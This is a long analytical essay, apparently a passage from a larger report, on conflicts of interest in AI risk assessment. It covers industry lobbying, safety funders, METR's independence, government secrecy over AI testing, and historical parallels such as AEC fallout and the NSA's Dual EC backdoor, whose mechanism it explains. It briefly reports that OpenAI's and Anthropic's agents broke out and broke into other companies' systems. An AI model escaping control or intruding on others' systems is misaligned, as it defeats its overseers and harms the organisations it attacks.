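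The attacks began before Coxon. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately suggested that some safety advocates were acting in their own interest or on behalf of hidden billionaires. Zeff (2025) reports in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that safety groups said the companies were trying to intimidate them. Baum's observation that skeptics mostly left the worried scholars alone no longer holds, and at least one senior OpenAI executive has joined the attacks.

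Critics can also think the alarm was overdone without attacking anyone. The newsletter Interconnects described Coxon's resignation as a fairly ordinary event that got attention because fear is the simplest story to tell, and it acknowledged that AI carries plenty of risks.

### The case against regulation

Some of the people in Johnston's network would probably oppose AI rules even if they had no money at stake. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible because they think delay kills people. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", since people die waiting for medicines that arrive late. Opponents of regulation also cite nuclear power, where exaggerated fear of accidents led countries to build reactors more slowly and burn more coal instead. Coal kills far more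 people than nuclear power does, through air pollution.

Free-market groups focus more on how governments behave. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, has argued that Congress should stop states from passing a patchwork of AI laws. A large company can hire lawyers to comply with fifty sets of rules, while a small competitor may give up. Donors to the pro-industry super PACs say they are trying to keep the United States from losing to China, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

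Someone could accept every finding in the international safety report and still make these arguments, which are stronger against some rules than others. A ban on training larger models might delay a medicine, but a duty to report incidents would hardly do so. Liability law is a poor safeguard against the worst dangers, because the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the value of what it owns, and no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

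Andreessen disputes the danger in one place in his manifesto, where he lists "existential risk" among the "zombie ideas" behind what he calls a campaign against technology. He may well believe this, as the founders of the Marshall Institute seem to have believed what they wrote about the climate.

### Money for researchers

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares how technology companies and cigarette makers have funded universities. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the public websites and résumés of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Among those who had published on the ethics of AI and whose funding they could determine, 32 out of 33 (97 percent) had at some point received money from a big technology company. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites this figure as a reason to think that companies influence even university research.

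The 97 percent includes professors whose only tie was a student fellowship, an internship or a past job. It leaves out 16 professors whose funding was unknown. If none of those 16 had ties, the share would fall to 65 percent. A narrower count covers grants and awards that companies gave directly to the professors.

| Professors with known funding | Received direct company funding | Share |
|---|---|---|
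| All computer science | 77 of 149 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 | 58% |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 of 33 | 58% |

The last two rows are the same, so these figures give no sign that companies singled out people who study AI's harms. They were paying for AI research in general. Abdalla and Abdalla also did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors, as Barnes and Bero had done for reviews of second-hand smoke. Companies have plenty of opportunity to produce a funding effect in AI, but these numbers don't show that they have.

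Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove intent, because no lawsuit has exposed the companies' internal files the way lawsuits exposed those of cigarette makers. They also admit to using the tobacco comparison partly because it provokes disgust. Their best evidence of interference comes from Google, which told its own scientists, in documents that later leaked, to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations staff on certain topics. Google has itself treated funding as a reason for distrust, questioning a watchdog group's research because Oracle, a Google rival, had paid for it.

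Hiscott cites a 2024 paper which found that AI papers written only by industry authors were about 73 percent more likely to be highly cited than those written only by academics. Better computers and higher salaries could explain much of this. But in the simulations of industrial selection described earlier, a difference in influence is enough for an approach to spread, whatever causes the difference. If companies favor researchers who look for technical fixes to bias, that approach will become more common, and fewer people will study whether anyone should deploy the system at all. Research on technical fixes may narrow the remedies that officials hear about, though it does not deny that AI can do harm.

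### Findings the companies kept back

According to a court filing that became public in November 2025, people who stopped using Facebook for a week in a 2020 Meta study reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the results, and school districts suing the company accuse it of burying evidence of harm. Meta replied that it had stopped because the method was flawed. That is possible, since people who know they have given up Facebook may feel better because they expect to. But Meta could have published the results with that warning and let other researchers test them. The case is about social media, so it is evidence of how one AI developer has treated bad news, not of what it knows about advanced AI.

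A more relevant accusation came in December 2025, when WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that this had contributed to at least two members of its economics team leaving. OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its research. That does not answer the accusation, because a company can expand its research and still withhold unwelcome results. But WIRED's sources were mostly anonymous, and outsiders have not seen the papers in question.

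If the reports are right, both companies kept information secret, as DuPont did with C8. A company that does this isn't disputing the science or the remedy, but it leaves the experts who write consensus assessments with less evidence, and it can then truthfully tell legislators that the published evidence is limited.

### An industry that contradicts itself

AI companies also publish findings that damage them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their own models had broken out. Philip Morris, by contrast, closed the laboratory that produced unwelcome results on nicotine. This contrast somewhat overstates the AI companies' openness, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems and the news might have come out anyway. Outsiders also cannot tell what else the companies know. Even so, people who argue that AI agents are dangerous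 can now cite the companies' own announcements as evidence.

The cigarette makers kept to one story, whereas AI companies differ publicly on regulation. Even Liggett, which had stayed away from the industry's meeting at the Plaza Hotel, did not admit that smoking caused cancer until 1997. Anthropic wants governments to be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funds a network that wants lighter rules. Reuters noted in October 2026 that Brockman has also urged safeguards. After Coxon resigned, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all endorsed finding ways to pace the development of frontier AI.

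Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on election spending, counts more than $180 million in contributions from AI companies, executives and investors and calls it an influence operation by the industry. That is a fair complaint about money in politics, but the total doesn't measure an effort to play down AI's risks, because it combines contributions from donors who were trying to defeat each other's candidates.

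There is clear evidence that Leading the Future and its donors have organized a campaign against regulation. Some participants also belittle the evidence of risk, mostly by attacking the people who present it. Investors and political operatives are more prominent in this than the companies that build the models. A doubt campaign like the tobacco industry's would require those companies to agree on a story, and they have a commercial reason not to. Baum foresaw that an AI company might promote its own designs as safe and cast doubt on the safety of its rivals' designs, as carmakers can.

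## Are the warnings about AI themselves a self-interested campaign?

Many critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger of their own products, which is the opposite of a doubt campaign. The critics disagree about the motive, which might be to distract people from present harms, to advertise, or to get rules that keep out competitors.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decisions, argues that AI executives talk about a future catastrophe to distract from discrimination and deepfakes, which look minor by comparison. Cigarette makers, by contrast, asked for more research. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. By September the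 president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the language of a second open letter, signed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. She praised the American companies' voluntary rules and later pushed to weaken much of the Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this in a secret meeting, and thinks they kept telling the story after seeing how well it worked.

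But the final Act, adopted in 2024, kept its rules on AI in hiring and policing and added duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models. Worry about catastrophe seems to have led to these extra duties. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction theory in survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The theory could still be true of legislators, who have less time than survey participants.

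The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, sees the warnings as salesmanship. It argues that they attract customers and investors by making flawed systems look all-powerful, and that they encourage an arms race with China. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. The salesmanship argument was stronger before AI agents broke into real companies' systems. A warning that such agents are powerful is accurate, though it may still help to sell them.

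The most common accusation is regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. David Sacks, then at the White House, accused Anthropic of it in October 2025. As Ough (2026) explains in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, public fear would lead to regulation, the leading companies would shape the rules, and complying would become so expensive that no newcomer could compete. There is a precedent in tobacco. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes, while smaller rivals complained that the law's advertising limits would protect Marlboro's lead. Their complaint had merit, but cigarettes were still deadly, and most health groups also wanted the law.

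### The money behind the warnings

Critics on the American right usually blame effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out rationally how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them concluded that advanced AI might destroy humanity and took jobs trying to prevent this, often at AI companies.

*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration wanted to avoid regulating AI because it feared losing ground to China and hurting the stock market. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other officials attacked effective altruism by name. The movement was a convenient target because about 70 percent of its members lean left and some have argued for open borders. Forlini describes the attacks as a way to discredit the wider worry about AI before it led to legislation.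 The attacks don't seem to have persuaded the public, since 63 percent of Americans in a recent poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

The critics are right that a few donors pay for much of the work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It gave $22.7 million to one research group in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. The Skype founder Jaan Tallinn helps fund another grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both men also invested in Anthropic.

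Bass (2026) wrote in a post on X that the Anthropic stock held by Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, was worth more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million in early 2025. Bass is a hostile critic, but the growth is plausible because investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion in March 2025 and nearly $1 trillion by September 2026. A donor who has given stock to a foundation can't keep the gains, but the groups the foundation supports can hope for larger grants if Anthropic prospers, so the conflict of interest passes from the donor to them.

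Such donors could also shape the field without corrupting anyone, through the industrial selection described earlier. If a foundation funds people who fear AI, those people will publish more papers, even if all of them are honest.

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which safety groups publicize alarming incidents, philanthropists subsidize journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear gives the safety groups more power. Each of those links has some basis, but donors did not cause OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face.

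There is also little evidence that anyone coordinates the network. Ough reports that the researcher Parker Thayer checked who promoted Jacob Coxon's resignation posts in their first minutes and found accounts belonging to people worried about AI, from circles with the same funders. Johnston used similar evidence against the critics of AI safety, and it is just as weak here, because people who share a belief will promote a post about it without being told to.

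### Is METR independent?

Much of the suspicion falls on METR, the nonprofit that investigated the OpenAI incident. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that groups like METR work inside AI companies and check on them. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team the same kind of access as employees, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

METR reports on its website that it is funded by donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of their models' output for free. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes its first large grant, which came through a group of donors that includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. Later supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and donors advised by Tallinn's fund. *Why donate?*, also by METR, states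 that METR cannot take gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. An earlier policy was less strict. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes on the Effective Altruism Forum, once wrote that METR was open to such gifts if they made up less than half its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes the most detailed case against METR. The free model use METR receives would otherwise cost millions of dollars. METR began as part of a research center that Coefficient Giving funded, and it recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient had also funded. Gyges suspects that this money was meant for METR all along but admits to having no proof. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at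 Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them.

There are ties to OpenAI as well. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the OpenAI incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, which explains the ties but doesn't settle how far to trust the findings.

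Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not legally audit a company. METR also has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic can send them away at any time. Amodei compared METR's staff to government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) applies a test from METR's own policy, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have materially less trust in an assessment. Bak-Coleman thinks most people would have less trust if the companies were BP and Shell. METR and 11 other organizations belong to a forum that has published a standard for independent evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the standard for overlooking recent employment and pending job offers, and for letting an evaluator's donors hold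 undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Some evaluators disclose a good deal anyway. Transluce reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees.

The critics disagree about which way these ties would bias METR's work. Gyges fears that METR will go easy on Anthropic, while Bass thinks it helps spread exaggerated fear. So far METR's published work fits neither description very well. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact confidential material, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had. METR's disagreement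 with Anthropic is mild, and one review can't reveal a pattern. A better check would be to have evaluators with different donors assess the same models, and then compare their conclusions, as Barnes and Bero did for second-hand smoke.

Replacing philanthropy with fees would not solve the problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that the company admits pooled or government funding would be better.

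### Alexander's defense

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) says he thinks the accusation is easy to refute. The first of his three reasons is that experts outside the companies are worried too. In a newer survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, more than half of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similar loss of power. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million.

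Alexander overstates slightly when he says that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because he gives no figures comparing them. But he has shown that the companies did not invent the fear. Selective philanthropy doesn't explain it either, since most academics who publish at AI conferences don't depend on Moskovitz or Tallinn for funding.

He next argues that some company leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. In 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he worried about a race in which companies would neglect safety. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to executives that a coalition of AI laboratories might prevent such a race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the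 company could raise more money and win.

This is good evidence that Amodei is sincere, because he said much the same thing in private as in public, whereas Exxon's and the cigarette makers' internal papers contradicted their public statements. But someone who has feared AI since 2013 may still prefer the safety rules that suit his company, perhaps without noticing, so an old belief can't show that the company's current proposals are disinterested. Hedley also illustrates the critics' complaint about the revolving door, since he now runs Guidelight, a member of the same evaluators' forum as METR.

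Alexander's last reason is that such a plot would be very bad for business. A company that calls its product a threat to humanity invites lawsuits, hostile voters and strict laws. Most industries behave as if he were right. Even Kayser-Bril notes that nuclear companies always played down the risk of catastrophe.

But warnings can also help a company. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his second essay on slowing AI down, that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond the same way. In an industry that competes fiercely for engineers, such a reputation is worth a lot of money. This weakens the claim that issuing warnings makes no commercial sense, though it doesn't make the warnings false.

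*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises an objection that Alexander's first two reasons do not address. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but objects that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so the new costs would fall on other companies. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

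### What Amodei's proposals would cost

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei's first essay, published in September 2026, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work among their staff, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first of these steps. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a sensible way to get competitors to agree, but it also suits whichever company is ahead, because the leader keeps its lead if every company slows down equally.

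A White House official told Curi that companies this worried were free to slow down their own models. Amodei argues that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. That explains why Anthropic won't stop, but it might still be able to slow down without that happening.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei announced the delay in November and called it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is substantial if the model would otherwise have been ready to train, but outsiders can't check whether it would have been.

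Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did, a wait of *d* days loses *d* × (1 − 1/*s*) days of work at the new speed. If it doubles the speed, Anthropic loses one week of work by waiting 14 days. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. With the same doubling, Anthropic would lose 30 to 45 days of work, and more if AI speeds up research further.

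| Proposal | Cost to Anthropic | Effect on competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside every frontier company | Small, since it has them already | Higher costs for companies that don't |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | Weeks of progress per model | The same wait, unless the law covers only models that advance the frontier |
| States free to pass stricter laws | More rules to follow | More rules to follow |
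| No protection from lawsuits for obeying the law | Continued liability | Continued liability |
| Tight controls on chip exports to China | Little | A serious obstacle for Chinese companies |

Karpf's description of the first essay as a set of proposals that all benefit Anthropic fits the second less well. Compulsory evaluators and export controls would help the company against its competitors. But the compulsory wait would slow the leaders while others caught up if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own promise does. A company trying to capture its regulator would probably also ask for a single weak national law and protection from lawsuits. Amodei rejects both in passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he thinks that obeying it should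 not shield companies from liability. His position on state laws is the opposite of Leading the Future's.

Some people who share Amodei's fears think he is offering far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, and the 14-day wait to slowing to 85. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent on the morning Amodei's essay appeared. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors expected the delays to cost much.

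Small sacrifices can't distinguish a sincere warning from a strategy, because a clever strategist would make them too. Internal documents could help. If a lawsuit produced memos in which executives privately called the danger exaggerated, those memos would be as damaging as the cigarette makers' files. Without such documents, the best evidence would come from a decision in which safety and profit clearly conflict. METR's Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies rarely make claims about risk precise enough for outsiders to check, so Anthropic would first have to say exactly what result would make it hold back a model. Suppose an evaluator Anthropic did not choose then finds that result just as a competitor releases a better model, and no law requires Anthropic to wait. Executives who believed their own warnings would publish the finding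 and hold the model back, while those using the warnings as a strategy would probably decide that the threshold had been too strict.

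## Could governments and security agencies undermine shared AI assessments?

A government can classify evidence about AI risks, which makes revealing it a crime, and decide who gets clearance to see it. AI companies can turn evaluators away and keep their own test results private, but they can't imprison anyone for publishing leaked results. If the assessors are civil servants, their superiors can reassign them or tell them what to study. A government agency also speaks for the state, so people who would discount a cigarette company's opinion on cancer may accept the agency's.

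Governments have conflicts of interest too. A state may want a technology for its military and also have a duty to warn citizens about its risks. Two American agencies faced this conflict long before AI, one over nuclear fallout and the other over encryption.

### The Atomic Energy Commission and fallout

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to develop nuclear weapons and atomic power, and left it to judge whether they were safe. From 1951 to 1962 the United States set off about 100 nuclear explosions above ground in Nevada.

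On May 19, 1953, the wind carried heavy fallout from a nuclear test named Harry over St. George, Utah, and officials told residents to stay indoors for a few hours. That spring, ranchers who had wintered their flocks near the test site lost about 4,400 of their 11,700 sheep. Some veterinarians who examined the animals suspected radiation, but the Atomic Energy Commission announced in January 1954 that radiation was not the cause. The ranchers sued and lost. *The Forgotten Guinea Pigs*, a House subcommittee's 1980 report, concluded that the agency had disregarded and suppressed evidence. In 1982 the judge in the ranchers' case ruled that the government had deceived his court, though an appeals court disagreed.

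Some of the AEC's errors were honest. In the early 1950s many radiation experts believed that small doses did no lasting harm, and the agency mostly measured radiation from outside the body. It paid little attention to radioactive iodine, which falls on pasture, passes into cows' milk and collects in children's thyroid glands. In the early 1960s Harold Knapp, one of the agency's own scientists, calculated that children in St. George who drank local milk could have received very high thyroid doses from the Harry test. Colleagues objected to his report, which came out in 1963 after a review.

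Other decisions are harder to excuse. After fallout fogged Kodak's film, the AEC agreed in 1951 to tell film manufacturers in advance about tests and where it expected the fallout to land. It gave dairy farmers no such warning. In a 1957 booklet, it told people living near the test site, "Your best action is not to be worried about fall-out." In 1965 Edward Weiss of the US Public Health Service counted 28 leukemia deaths in two Utah counties, compared with an expected 19. Chance alone would produce an excess that large about 3 percent of the time, so the result called for more research. An AEC official warned the commissioners that such research could bring bad publicity, lawsuits and trouble for the test program. Weiss's paper stayed unpublished until the late 1970s.

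The agency also used classification. On March 1, 1954, a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers expected. Fallout reached inhabited atolls and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told reporters that the islanders looked "well and happy". The agency waited until February 1955 to publish its estimate that such fallout could threaten lives across about 7,000 square miles. It had a real reason for secrecy, because radioactive debris can reveal how a bomb works. But Japanese chemists had already analyzed ash from the boat, and Soviet scientists could collect their own debris, so the delay mainly kept the facts from Americans who were deciding whether to support the tests.

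In 1955 the US Atomic Energy Commission kept Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations, from presenting a paper at a United Nations conference in Geneva. At first it let the UN take the blame. Later that year the General Assembly set up a committee of scientists from 15 countries, including the Soviet Union, to review the effects of radiation. The United States supported the committee partly to head off demands for an end to nuclear testing. Both superpowers tried to use the committee, but neither got the report it wanted. In 1958 the members reported that even the smallest doses might cause genetic damage, and they turned down a Soviet proposal to call for an immediate halt to tests.

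Lawsuits opened the tobacco companies' files, but suing the federal government was harder. In 1984 a federal judge found the government negligent in 10 of 24 test cases brought by cancer patients and their families over nuclear tests in Nevada. An appeals court threw out the judgment in 1987 because the law shields the government from suits over its policy choices. The National Cancer Institute later estimated that the tests would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 thyroid cancers over the lifetimes of the people exposed. The range is wide partly because nobody took the right measurements at the time.

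The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could not completely hide fallout from nuclear tests, since anyone with the right instruments could measure it. In St. Louis, scientists asked families for children's milk teeth and found rising levels of radioactive strontium in them. Outsiders can test an AI model independently only if its developer has released it. A government that controlled access to unreleased models could therefore hide more than the AEC did.

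### A weakened encryption standard

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. It advises the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, on encryption standards that companies around the world adopt. In 2006 NIST approved four ways for computers to generate random numbers, including one called Dual EC that had come from the NSA.

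Encryption depends on such numbers, because anyone who can predict them can work out the secret keys made from them. Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that a computer can easily multiply by a number. Working backward from the result to the number would take impossibly long. The standard gave two points, *P* and *Q*, and the generator kept a secret number *s*. It produced each output in two steps:

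1. Multiply *P* by *s* and take the result's horizontal coordinate as the new secret number, *t*.
2. Multiply *Q* by *t*, take the horizontal coordinate, drop 16 bits, and output the rest.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *d* × *Q*. After seeing one output, they can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, one of which gives the point *t* × *Q*. Multiplying that point by *d* gives *t* × *P*, whose horizontal coordinate is the generator's next secret number. They can use the next output to check which guess was right, and from then on they can predict everything the generator produces, while the numbers stay unpredictable to anyone who doesn't know *d*.

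Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007 without accusing anyone of exploiting it. Emails released later show that a NIST scientist had asked in 2004 where *Q* came from. A contractor working on the standard replied that the NSA had rejected a more transparent way of choosing *Q*, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly.

Using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the *New York Times* reported in September 2013 that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a program whose aims included influencing encryption standards. NIST advised against using Dual EC within days and withdrew it in 2014. Reuters reported that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products, though RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. The NSA has never admitted that it knows *d*, and nobody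 outside the agency has been able to show that it does. But the refusal to explain *Q*, the leaked budget and the payment together make deliberate tampering by far the most likely explanation.

Other people also exploited the weakness. In 2012 intruders gained access to the code for Juniper Networks' firewalls, which used Dual EC, and replaced *Q* with a point of their own.

NIST's outside advisers concluded in 2014 that the institute had relied too heavily on the NSA's expertise and needed more cryptographers of its own. NIST's staff had noticed the problem with *Q* but deferred to the NSA, which knew more.

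### The unexplained seeds

After Dual EC, people looked again at other numbers the NSA had supplied. A federal standard adopted in 2000 included elliptic curves that the agency had generated from long "seed" numbers, without explaining where the seeds came from. A computer scrambled each seed to produce a curve, so nobody could have picked a weak curve directly. But if the NSA knew of a secret flaw affecting one curve in a million, it could have tried seeds until one produced a flawed curve. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in 2013 that he no longer trusted the curves' constants.

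In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that one of its models had traced the seeds used to generate the curves in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result. This finding makes a back door in those curves much less plausible.

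The NSA had apparently done honest work but still spent years under suspicion, which it could have prevented by publishing its method at the start. Later even insiders could not reliably explain the method, because an NSA employee wrongly remembered that the seeds came from a joke phrase. An AI assessment could face the same suspicion. If a government announces that a model is safe but won't say how it tested the model, people who distrust that government can't tell whether the result is sound or just convenient.

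### The American testing center

NIST also houses the US government's main AI testing office. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and later, in the fall of 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that told the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers, as Budd (2026) noted in a letter to the White House. A week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. The officials feared that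 models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center would keep testing models internally.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted the security concerns but asked the administration to let the center publish where possible. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained in August that the center had also stopped reporting whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda, which Trump had told it to study in his own AI plan. But Khanna (2026) also cited an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that the center and its British counterpart had released in July, so publication had not stopped entirely.

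On November 8, an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said that the administration had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The official explanation had come out a month earlier. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two weeks after the Associated Press story the center did publish something, a draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, which it opened for comment in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).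 ("SI", for super intelligence, is Trump's preferred term for AI.)

Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has produced an example of an altered finding. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and money, both of which it needs. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. One director lasted four days in April, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July. In May, Fall had called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI, as quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

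Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes another sign of weakness at the American institute. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their newest models in 2026 listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by the American one. Outsiders can't tell whether the American testers found fewer flaws or reported them only in secret.

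### The secret framework

The June order also called for a voluntary framework under which companies would let the government examine their most capable models before release. The White House finished it by August 1 but would not disclose its contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text and for the legal authority behind it. The group wants rigorous testing but objects that the government is choosing, without any outside oversight, which products companies may release (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

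In September the government handed over 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly". On October 30 the government refused to release the 30 records most directly related to the framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of those records.

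| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order, cited as covering the legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about "trusted partners" cleared for early access | 46 | National security, the same law, confidential business information |

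The framework may contain the government's standard of evidence for AI. While it stays secret, outsiders can't tell what it means when a model passes, or whether officials hold every company to the same standard. Withholding these records doesn't make any finding about risk look weaker, though, because the records aren't findings about risk.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those who told the center to stop publishing. His office refused to release the framework, and three of the center's senior staff were to report to him and one other official. This gives one office a great deal of control over what the public learns, but it doesn't show that Cairncross has misused that control.

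### The case for secrecy

A detailed report on a dangerous model can create new risks. If testers explain how they got a model to break into a power company's network, attackers can follow the same steps. Even a published threshold could help a developer who wanted to stay just below it. Budd also worried that foreign governments might steal the technology or feed false data into American systems.

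These reasons justify withholding methods more often than conclusions. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 stated that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Officials can use that conclusion, and a hacker learns little from it. The AEC, by contrast, withheld the size of the area that fallout could make deadly, which people needed to know to protect themselves.

Selective secrecy is more misleading than total secrecy. A government that published its reassuring results and classified the alarming ones would act like the propagandist in the simulation by Weatherall and colleagues, which misleads by sharing only studies that point one way. The center's record so far shows no clear pattern. Publishing the flaws of a Chinese model and not those of American ones would suggest favoritism, but it also stopped publishing on Chinese propaganda.

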